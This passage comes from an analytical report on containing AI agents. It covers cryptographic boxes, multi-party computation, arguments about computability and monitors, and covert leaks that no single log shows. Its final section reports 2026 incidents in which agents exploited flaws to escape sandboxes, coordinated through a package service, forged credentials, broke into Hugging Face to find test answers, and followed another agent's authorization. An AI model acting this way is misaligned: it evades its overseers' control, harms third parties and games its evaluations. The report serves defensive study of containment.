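Craig Gentry solved this problem in 2009 with a step called *bootstrapping*. The owner supplies an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the computer uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. Decrypting removes the old noise, and running the procedure adds a limited amount of new noise. The computer gets a fresh encryption of the same bit without access to the unencrypted bit or key.

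### The keys, the arbiter and the release

Christiano's box works as follows:

1. The owner generates a public and a secret key, and keeps the secret key away from the machine that will run the AI.
2. The owner encrypts the AI and all the data it needs. The machine runs the AI for a fixed time and ends up with an encrypted answer.
3. The owner destroys the AI. The machine then runs the *arbiter*, a program that tests the answer, also under encryption.
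4. The owner decrypts one bit, the arbiter's verdict. If the answer failed, the owner decrypts nothing else.
5. If the answer passed, the owner decrypts the permitted output.

In Christiano's main example, the answer is the code of a second AI. The arbiter tests whether this AI is certifiably "friendly" (roughly, safe for humanity). If it passes, the machine runs the second AI under encryption, and the owner decrypts only its output.

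The first AI can have no noticeable effect unless the encryption fails. Suppose it could make the machine do something noticeable, such as run hotter. An observer could then use a thermometer to tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program of the same length. But if the encryption is secure, no efficient observer without the key can tell the two apart. This argument covers every strategy the AI might follow, as a containment guarantee requires.

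The encryption also prevents leaks through timing, which seL4's proofs leave out. The machine cannot follow a branch that depends on a hidden bit, so the AI cannot send a message through the pattern of branches its program takes, as one commenter on Christiano's post worried it could. If the program should return a when a hidden bit t is 1 and b when t is 0, the machine computes both and then t·a + (1 − t)·b, so it performs the same operations whatever the AI is computing.

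The argument doesn't cover the machines that encrypt and decrypt data or store the key. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that a cipher machine gave off signals that revealed the messages it was encrypting, although the cipher was unbreakable. Christiano acknowledges that operations on the key could leak this way, and suggests doing them on a quantum computer.

### Whether the right program ran

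Encryption hides the computation from the machine's operator but does not show that the operator ran the right program. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a 1, so a careless or dishonest operator could skip the arbiter and hand over an encrypted 1 as its verdict. The owner would then decrypt an untested answer.

The boxed AI cannot cause this substitution, because it cannot influence the operator. But the owner still has to trust the operator, run the machine personally, or demand a zero-knowledge proof that the right program ran. The proof would have to cover every operation on the ciphertexts, and there are far more of these operations than in the original program.

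### How much an answer can carry

The answer is itself a channel from the AI to whoever reads it. A 65,536-bit answer can hold 8,192 characters of text, enough for a persuasive letter, while a 256-bit answer can hold only 32.

Length matters less if the AI has little choice about what to write. Christiano suggests asking questions with a single correct answer that the arbiter can check. If asked to list the prime factors of a large number in ascending order, the AI can choose only whether to answer, even if the answer is a thousand digits long. If the arbiter would accept several answers, the AI can pass information by choosing among them, like the attacker on Rinberg and colleagues' server.

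The AI also has a small influence through its choice of whether to answer. A commenter pointed out that an AI might refuse in the hope that its owner would try again with a similar AI and more computing power. Each new attempt also reveals another bit, so the limit has to apply to all the runs together.

Another commenter objected that the AI can send the arbiter millions of bits and might find a way to corrupt it. Christiano replied that the arbiter should be simple enough for its designers to prove how it behaves on every input. Such a proof is realistic for a program that multiplies prime factors, but much less realistic for one that judges another AI.

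### A test that nobody has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought it very unlikely that people would learn to certify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly AI directly. The proof techniques he had in mind were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions as the AI modified itself. Certifying a finished AI from a hostile source would require much stronger techniques.

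Christiano replied that the AI could supply the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But the owner would still have to define "friendly" formally, and Christiano conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem. Such a definition is easy to get wrong, as PocketFlow's empty safety condition showed.

Christiano also replied that the box is useful even without such a test. An arbiter could check whether the AI has found a short program that correctly predicts some physical data, and release only "yes" or "no". This seems right, but it limits the box to a narrow range of questions.

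### Who holds the key

Whoever holds the secret key can ignore the arbiter. One commenter imagined an owner who decrypts a rejected answer out of curiosity. Deleting rejected answers would help if the owner reliably did it.

If the box held a superintelligent AI, whoever controlled the key and the test would decide whether and when to release it. Critics on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his proposal, think this concentration of power might be as dangerous as the AI.

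The owner can reduce both risks by splitting the key. If there are five key-holders and any three can decrypt, two curious holders learn nothing. Three could still conspire to decrypt, and three could block the release of a harmless answer by refusing to take part. The critics also suggest having several parties run the whole computation jointly, and estimate that this would multiply the encryption's computational overhead by another 100 or more. Splitting only the key adds much less, because the holders need to work together only to create the key and to decrypt.

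### Could an AI break the encryption?

The containment argument assumes that the encryption is secure, and AI systems have become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering as protection against quantum computers. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement.

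The second attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, reduced from 10 rounds to 7. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still far from practical, because the attacker needs 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen texts.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green called the HAWK result very meaningful and the AES result a small step. He was struck that the HAWK attack used only known tools, applied more thoroughly than before. Green expects symmetric ciphers to hold up well. He is less sure about public-key encryption, because too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind it to rule out good attacks that remain undiscovered.

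Homomorphic encryption belongs to this less certain group. Smart explains in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (2024) that it builds on "learning with errors", a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK uses a different lattice problem, so the July attack does not carry over.

Anthropic's next results, four papers on lattice cryptography published in November, came closer. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two NIST encryption and signature standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A group of outside cryptographers called the scale "galactic" but expected improvements soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude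 Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the work lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which have extra regularity, and raises its confidence in unstructured ones. The fastest homomorphic schemes use structured lattices. An owner could switch to unstructured lattices or use longer keys, but either would make the box slower. In Gentry's original scheme, the computation needed to refresh a bit grows roughly with the sixth power of the security level, so doubling that level would take about 64 times as much computation.

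The boxed AI is in a worse position than an ordinary attacker because it never sees the ciphertexts. Even if it discovered a weakness in the encryption, it would have to choose its hidden values so that the ciphertexts changed in a way someone outside could notice, and it would have to do this without seeing the random numbers used to encrypt them. A more mundane danger is that somebody keeps a copy of the encrypted AI and decrypts it years later with a better attack, so the owner should destroy the ciphertexts after the run.

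### The cost of homomorphic encryption

The LessWrong critics' main objection is the slowdown. They estimate that homomorphic encryption makes a computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower. A reply that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 11.6 days. Even with several breakthroughs in hardware and algorithms, they expect a slowdown of 10 to 100 times.

The critics' figures are not quite consistent. They say that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds, compared with nanoseconds for ordinary numbers, which is a slowdown of up to 9 billion times and far outside the range they give. The 9-second figure is also out of date, since current open-source libraries need well under a second on a large server. But even a tenth of a second is 100 million times as long as a nanosecond. Some schemes pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and process them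 together, which can bring the average slowdown for suitable calculations back into the critics' range.

The critics also give a formula for the computation required, λ⁴ · 2ᴸ, where λ is the security level and L is the circuit's depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another. If this formula were right, each extra level of depth would double the computation, and 100 levels would multiply it by about 10³⁰, so no language model could ever run under encryption.

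Bootstrapping removes the kind of growth shown in the formula, which the critics say includes bootstrapping. Each operation takes the same amount of computation at any depth in the circuit, so the total is proportional to the number of operations. A circuit with 100 levels of 1,000 operations each needs about 100,000 refreshes, and one with 200 such levels needs about 200,000. The doubling fits a scheme without bootstrapping, where multiplying two equally noisy ciphertexts doubles the number of digits in the noise.

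The critics also count the computation needed to train a model under encryption, but Christiano's box only has to run a finished model, which takes far less. Their conclusion still seems right for today's large models, because each encrypted operation takes enough computation to support it even without the exponential growth. Even FlashProve's proofs appear to take little computation by comparison.

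### Three computers instead of one key

Terrisse has spent several years looking for a box that doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. His first plan, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), required a quantum computer. It used a quantum scheme by Min Liang that was meant to provide perfect secrecy while slowing computation by at most a factor of three. In *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*, Terrisse then reported a flaw in the scheme, which Liang has not confirmed, and a fix that covers only some quantum operations.

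His latest proposal, *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026), uses *secure multi-party computation*, in which several computers jointly run a program that none of them can see. The method dates from the 1980s. To hide the number 4, the owner picks a random straight line that has the value 4 at x = 0, such as 4 + 3x, and gives each computer one point on it:

| | Computer 1 (x = 1) | Computer 2 (x = 2) | Computer 3 (x = 3) | Hidden value (x = 0) |
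|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| 5 + 2x | 7 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Sum | 14 | 19 | 24 | 9 |
| Product | 49 | 90 | 143 | 20 |

Each computer adds or multiplies only its own numbers. The sums lie on a new line with the value 9 at x = 0. The products lie on a parabola, which three points determine, and its value at x = 0 is 3·49 − 3·90 + 143 = 20. After a multiplication, the computers exchange random-looking numbers to get back to a line, because further multiplications would otherwise need more than three points.

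A single point reveals nothing, since a line through it can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use arithmetic modulo a prime or something similar, which makes all these values equally likely. No amount of computing power or mathematical insight would help an AI, so this design addresses the worry about broken encryption.

In exchange, the owner has to trust that no two of the three computers pool their points. Terrisse's version also assumes that all three follow the protocol and have private connections. If ordinary encryption protects those connections, the scheme again depends on unproven assumptions, because anyone who taps the connections needs only to break that encryption.

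Terrisse ran the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, at about a third of its normal speed. But all three sets of points were on one machine, so the demonstration included no network delays. He recommends placing the computers at least a kilometer apart, because researchers have demonstrated covert channels that work over 87.5 meters. The computers must exchange messages once for every layer of multiplications. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so a circuit with 100,000 layers would be delayed by at least a third of a second. With computers on opposite sides of the Earth, the delay would be more than an hour. A language model would also require the computers to exchange a great deal of data, which the demonstration did not measure.

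### An agent that has to act

Christiano's box suits problems that the owner can pose once and whose answers a simple program can check. The example agent, however, has to interact with the outside world while it works.

The owner can encrypt the whole `/workspace` folder in advance, so reading files is easy. But the company that runs the search index needs to see each search phrase, so somebody has to decrypt it first. Twenty 50-character phrases can hold up to 8,000 bits, more than thirty times the length of a 256-bit key. The arbiter would have to decide whether each phrase reveals a secret, the same judgement that was too hard to put into a compliance circuit.

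The owner could avoid these releases by putting a copy of the index inside the box. An ordinary program can find a word in a sorted index of a million entries by looking at about 20 of them. Under homomorphic encryption, the machine has to process all one million, since skipping some would reveal that they were irrelevant. The final report would still have to leave the box, and the agent could word a useful report in many ways.

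If the agent needs live data or has to change something outside the box, every action requires another decryption, so the machine holding the secret key acts as a gateway. The encryption still prevents the agent from attacking the computer it runs on or signalling through its timing, but it doesn't help the gateway make correct decisions.

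## The computability argument against containment, and the replies

The designs so far all try to contain an agent whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment of a very capable AI is impossible in principle. They use computability theory, the study of what computers can work out given unlimited time and memory. Their theorem is correct, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. An older result about what a monitor can enforce bears more directly on proofs about an agent's log.

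### A program that does harm only if another program stops

The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure's answer about this program would be wrong either way.

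Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly determines whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. T cannot harm anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm does harm exactly if T stops.
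4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops on I. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Harm therefore cannot exist.

The same construction works for the example agent's policy. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and reads `/home/keys.txt` if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742 and still unproved, is that no such number exists. The operator would have to settle the conjecture to know whether this short program will ever break the policy.

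*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, traces the computability argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

### From all programs to one AI

The theorem is about a procedure that has to classify every program. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI can simulate any program on any input and perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

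These assumptions do not seem to be enough. A program that simulates whatever it receives and then discards the result is harmless, and easy to recognize as harmless, even if its programming language includes a harmful command that it never uses. The difficulty arises only if the result of an arbitrary computation can trigger the harm, which containment is meant to prevent. The proof itself depends on such containment. Alfonseca and colleagues treat T as harmless because it is isolated, even though nobody can predict what it will do.

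They also ask for more than Lampson did. Their control strategy must stop the AI from acting when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise, whereas Lampson accepted that a confined program might fail to work. The operator needs a perfect judge only if they insist on allowing every harmless action.

The title of the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* goes well beyond the theorem, but the text makes the narrower claim that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* argues on similar grounds that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. But an unpredictable agent can still be contained. A gateway can stop the example agent after 20 steps even though nobody can predict which phrases it will search for.

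### Containing a program without predicting it

A gateway in front of the Goldbach program doesn't have to determine whether the search will end. If the program requests `/home/keys.txt`, the gateway denies access. PocketFlow's proof works this way, since it covers every sequence of actions, and seL4's proof holds for any program that runs on the kernel.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it handles only highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would be unrestricted. This is a good objection to verifying the AI itself, but the proofs for PocketFlow and seL4 cover the software around it. The objection is stronger for harms that a gateway cannot recognize from the request, such as a misleading report.

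An operator can also limit how long the agent runs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation and so always finishes, but an agent uses it in a loop that may never end. A step counter like the example agent's guarantees that the run ends if each step is also limited. The operator could then, in principle, check every possible run, but in practice there are too many. If each of the 20 steps could return any of 1,024 results, there would be 2²⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁶⁰.

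Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default, which amounts to a gateway. A step limit doesn't cover a script that the agent starts on another machine.

The remaining option is to reject any program that has not been proved safe, as in proof-carrying code. The checker can reject the Goldbach program as unproved. If its proof rules are sound, it never accepts a harmful program, but the theorem implies that it must reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that is small but never zero. But if a checker can reject unproved programs, all of its errors can be rejections of harmless ones.

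CSER makes a similar point by noting that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. It adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This second point is less convincing for coding agents, which constantly write and run new programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *busy beavers*, very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, about 40 machines with only five states were still unresolved, because nobody had proved that they run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled them all with a proof checked by the program Coq. So hard individual cases can be solved with enough work, even without a general procedure. But these machines are far simpler than any AI, and they took decades to settle.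 An operator who wants a proof would do better to write simple software with the proof in mind than to analyse whatever program an AI produces.

### What a monitor can enforce

A gateway does not have to predict what the agent will do, but it can enforce only some policies. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has access only to the current run, so the policy must apply to each run separately. It also has no information about future steps, so it cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will correct it.

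A monitor can therefore enforce only *safety properties*. These are policies for which every violation becomes detectable at a definite point in the run, and nothing afterwards can undo it. The table applies this to the example agent.

| Policy | Safety property? | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 20 steps. | Yes | Yes, by blocking step 21 |
| The agent never searches after reading `notes.txt`. | Yes | Yes, by blocking the search |
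| With no step limit, the agent eventually sends a report. | No, because it could always still send one | No |
| The agent sends a report within 60 seconds. | Yes | No, because the monitor cannot stop the clock |
| The searches reveal nothing about `notes.txt`. | No, because it depends on other runs | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |

Even for the policies it can enforce, the monitor must see every relevant step, be able to stop the program and be safe from tampering. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that a rule against sending has to cover them all, which is again the assumption of effect exclusivity.

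*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents that use tools. A gate can enforce a daily limit on payments, or a rule that the agent sends nothing after its user withdraws permission. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because it again needs a fallible judge of what a text means. Delaying actions would make some further policies enforceable. For example, a mechanism that holds each payment until a confirmation arrives can ensure that every payment is confirmed, but a gate that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot.

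*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter can reliably distinguish harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones for some specially constructed models. The result concerns the content of text, so it doesn't rule out a gateway that checks which file or tool an agent requests.

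### Two permitted logs that reveal a secret

Suppose `/workspace/notes.txt` records whether a company will accept a takeover offer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The agent behaves as follows:

| Step | If the secret bit is 0 | If the secret bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read `/workspace/notes.txt` | read `/workspace/notes.txt` |
| 2 | search for "holiday policy" | search for "travel policy" |
| 3 | search for "travel policy" | search for "holiday policy" |
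| 4 | send the report | send the report |

Every step in both logs is permitted, and neither search phrase mentions the offer. But if the company that runs the search index knows how the agent behaves, it can learn the secret from the order of the searches.

An honest agent that always searches for "holiday policy" first produces the same log as the leaking agent when the bit is 0. As Zhao argued, even a complete log is therefore not enough to determine whether anything leaked. The leak is the difference between what the agent does when the bit is 0 and what it does when the bit is 1, and the log records only one of those runs.

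*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a policy about the whole set of runs a system can produce. Noninterference, which seL4's proofs address, is an example. Removing possible runs never breaks a safety property, but it can create a leak. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. A refinement proof like PocketFlow's, which shows that a detailed model does only what a simpler one allows, therefore doesn't automatically preserve the simpler model's guarantee against leaks.

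*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. In its example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday, and the assistant offers Tuesday if the user has a confidential interview that week and Thursday if the user has an ordinary meeting instead. Either offer is acceptable by itself, but the choice between them reveals why the user is busy. No single run violates the policy, because a violation is a difference between two runs. A monitor that judges runs separately and never flags a permitted one therefore detects none of these leaks, however sophisticated it is.

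In a similar example, nine language models approved almost all of the actions when they judged them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed makes this comparison.

### Preventing leaks

A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may send nothing after it has read a file. Blocking all of the example agent's searches after it reads `notes.txt` would stop both runs in the table, but it would also stop the honest agent. Tracking secret data through the program and blocking only outputs that contain it would be less restrictive, but would miss this leak because nothing from the notes appears in the search phrases.

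Pandey and colleagues mention an older method that runs a program once for each level of secrecy. The operator could give one copy of the agent a blank notes file and let only that copy send searches. A second copy would read the real notes, receive the same search results and write the report. The searches could then reveal nothing about the notes except through their timing. But the agent could no longer search for anything it had learned from the notes, which may be why the operator gave it them in the first place.

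The operator could instead try to prove that the agent's searches are the same for every possible secret. Clarkson and Schneider show how to extend standard proof methods to policies whose violations are always visible in a fixed number of runs, such as two. But *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) notes that Alloy, a tool for analysing software designs, cannot check noninterference because it tests each run separately.

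Such proofs are especially hard for language-model agents, because they require an adequate model of how the agent chooses its actions. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that use tools, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it. Without a proof, the operator can compare runs, but randomness makes this slow because many runs are needed. Suppose the agent's first search is for "holiday policy" in 60% of runs if the bit is 0 and in 40% if it is 1. The operator would need roughly a hundred runs with each value to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

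### What this means for proofs about a log

A compliance proof has a single log as its witness, which suits safety properties. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for AI agents' tool calls, relies on the fact that a safety property, applied to a finite recorded run, becomes a formula that a solver can decide. A zero-knowledge circuit could check the same formula. But no formula about one log can express the claim that the searches revealed nothing about the notes. The operator can instead prove that the agent met a stricter rule, which forbids searching after reading the notes, but only if the agent worked that way.

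The operator can prove more with a second run if the agent is deterministic and the operator has committed to its model and software. The operator could run the agent again with the other value of the secret bit and prove in zero knowledge that both runs sent the same searches in the same order. Because a bit has only two values, this would show that the searches did not depend on it, as long as everything else stayed the same. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try, so the operator would need a proof about the agent's software that covers all of them at once.

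## The agent escapes of 2026, tested against each kind of guarantee

In 2026, AI agents escaped from environments that Anthropic and OpenAI had meant to keep them in. The companies have reported which safeguards failed, so the incidents can be used to test the guarantees discussed so far. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in a service they were allowed to use. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfigured test environment had let its models onto the internet. In September, another OpenAI model misused an ordinary network service.

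### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. But they could fetch software from an internal package service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in this service to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to their test tasks.

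An unknown flaw in the permitted exit was one of several problems. The agents used the package service as a message board, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. The first message dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed such activity later that month. After heavy use crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, says the rebuild left a weeks-old flaw in the service's Linux kernel unpatched. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

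The agents' persistence would have been hard to predict. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check that, so the attack gained them nothing. A containment guarantee has to hold against pointless behaviour like this as well as against sensible plans.

By the time OpenAI began stopping the agents on 19 July, they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes their 91-page analysis. The analysis focuses on how the agents collaborated and covers only 7 to 13 July.

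### Anthropic's evaluations and OpenAI's September training run

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with it, and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes the internet access to a configuration error.

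Two of the three organizations had not noticed the incidents, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. The incidents were also rare. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who checked a random 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

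The September case involved the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as `code.example` into network addresses. Green describes an agent that used DNS to reach a remote chatbot during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says the model exploited a DNS misconfiguration, so the case involved a configuration error as well as misuse of a permitted service.

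OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was far better than in July, but a small secret such as a key could still have leaked in that time.

### How the guarantees would have fared

The comparison below is this report's analysis, not a finding of any investigation. No public evidence indicates that either company used any of these guarantees in the affected environments. "Valid" means the proof or signature would still have passed verification after the agent escaped.

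| Guarantee | OpenAI, July | Anthropic | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference proof | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Compliance proof | Valid under a rule about destinations; a stricter gateway might have prevented the escape | Would have revealed it, if the rule covered outside addresses | Valid, unless the rule covered DNS lookups |
| Attestation | Valid | Would have revealed the error beforehand, if the measurement covered the network settings | Would have revealed the error beforehand, if the measurement covered the DNS settings |
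| Verified framework | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Solver-checked policy | Valid, unless the query allowed for a flaw in the package service | Would have revealed the error beforehand, if the solver read the actual settings | Valid, unless the policy included DNS lookups |

Inference proofs would have passed verification because the committed models did write the commands. But the proofs could have helped investigators determine which model wrote each command in July, when an unreleased research model drove the main attack and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

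The verified framework fails for a different reason, which is that an agent in a cybersecurity test has to run code it has written, using a tool like `run_shell`. PocketFlow's theorem would have remained true while that code did the damage. Without the tool, the agents would have been much easier to contain, but OpenAI could not have run the test. A verified kernel such as seL4 would not have closed the July exit either, because its proofs do not cover the code of a gateway or package service.

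Attestation would have confirmed in July that the machines had loaded the software OpenAI intended, including its flaws. It might still have helped indirectly. A verifier with a list of vulnerable versions could have detected the unpatched kernel. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not run on these evaluations. If an outside party had required an attested monitor, as Proof-of-Guardrail does for safety checks, the monitor's absence would have been obvious.

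The monitor might have made a real difference after the escape. When OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new safeguards, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. This was a favourable test, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors.

### Rules about destinations and rules about requests

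If OpenAI's policy in July had been that a sandbox may contact only the package service, the agents' requests from the sandbox would have obeyed it, because the forbidden connections began at the service. A compliance proof about the sandbox's log would therefore have been valid.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. A stricter gateway could have limited both. For example, the operator could approve 512 packages and let the agent send only a number from 1 to 512, which the gateway would use to write the request. Each request could then carry at most 9 bits, and the agent could not shape it to exploit a flaw in the service. This would probably have prevented both the message board and the escape, unless the gateway itself had a flaw. The gateway would not have needed a zero-knowledge proof, but the agents would have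 lost access to every other package.

The July incident also shows why a gateway has to check who authorized a request. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent told it to. A gateway that required the operator's signature would not have accepted the other agent's permission. However, agents obtained the package service's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. If they had been able to get the operator's key too, they could have forged requests, and the proof that the operator had signed them would still have verified.

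Anthropic's transcripts contained the evidence. Checking each run for outside addresses as soon as it ended could have revealed the first incident much sooner than the review of 141,006 runs did. The check would have needed a complete record of connections and a rule written independently of the faulty settings.

### Checking the settings before the run

The test environment in Anthropic's case belonged to another company, and remote attestation is meant for that situation. Anthropic could have refused to send a model to any machine that did not attest to an offline configuration. This would have prevented the escape if the error was in software or settings that the TEE measures. If the error was in a router outside the machine, the measurement would have been correct and the model would still have been online.

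A solver could also have found the error by returning an outside host that the agent could contact, but only if its input was the network settings in force. If its input had been a document with the words "no internet access", it would have proved only that the document allowed no escape. The source-integrity gap therefore applies to network configurations as well as logs.

For the September escape, the operator would also have had to think of DNS as a way out. A policy that lists only programs and hosts may leave out the DNS lookup that comes before a connection. The operator can model lookups as a separate route, or answer them from a fixed table inside the sandbox so none has to leave it.

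### Counting the flaws an escape needs

In July, the solver's answer would have depended on how much the query trusted the package service. The network had two relevant links:

sandbox → package service  
package service → internet

If the query assumes that the package service only downloads packages, the solver finds no way for an agent to send its own requests to the internet. But if the query lets the agent take over any one component it can reach, the solver identifies the package service as the component whose failure lets the agent out. With a separate filter between the service and the internet, an escape would need two failures.

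OpenAI says its new network controls are similarly meant to keep a single compromised workload or service from opening a path to the internet. Given an accurate description of the network, a solver could prove that the controls achieve this. With 30 components, it would have to cover 30 single failures, or 435 pairs if two could fail together. But the July agents combined several flaws, and no solver can determine how many an agent will find. The proof would show how many flaws an escape needs, which is useful for comparing designs, but it would not guarantee containment.

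### Green on whether sandboxing is enough

Green's post of 30 September asks whether sandboxes can contain such agents. He tries to avoid working on AI and mostly weighs other people's arguments. He thinks the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites. He also stresses that agents were still escaping in September.

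Green is concerned that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence each other. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he points out that the July agents left instructions in a shared package cache, which changed what other agents did. He compares this with a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. To spread among agents in this way, a message would have to hijack an agent, and that agent would have to pass it on. Both could happen with personal agents that share email and documents. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but adds that nobody has yet seen this outside tests.

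Checking each sandbox separately would miss this danger. If two copies of the example agent may both store and fetch files in a shared cache, one could store a message and the other could fetch it, and each log would show only permitted actions. The operator would need a form of noninterference, in which nothing one agent receives depends on what the other did. Giving each agent its own read-only copy of the packages would achieve much of this without any proof.

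Other experts disagree more about emphasis than substance. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) for stronger sandboxes, and his group has published work on software and hardware that would make escapes harder. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone, and adds monitoring, training and other controls. These controls can limit the damage from an escape, but a monitor that raises an alarm afterwards cannot support the claim that no other effect was possible.

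### What the laboratories have promised

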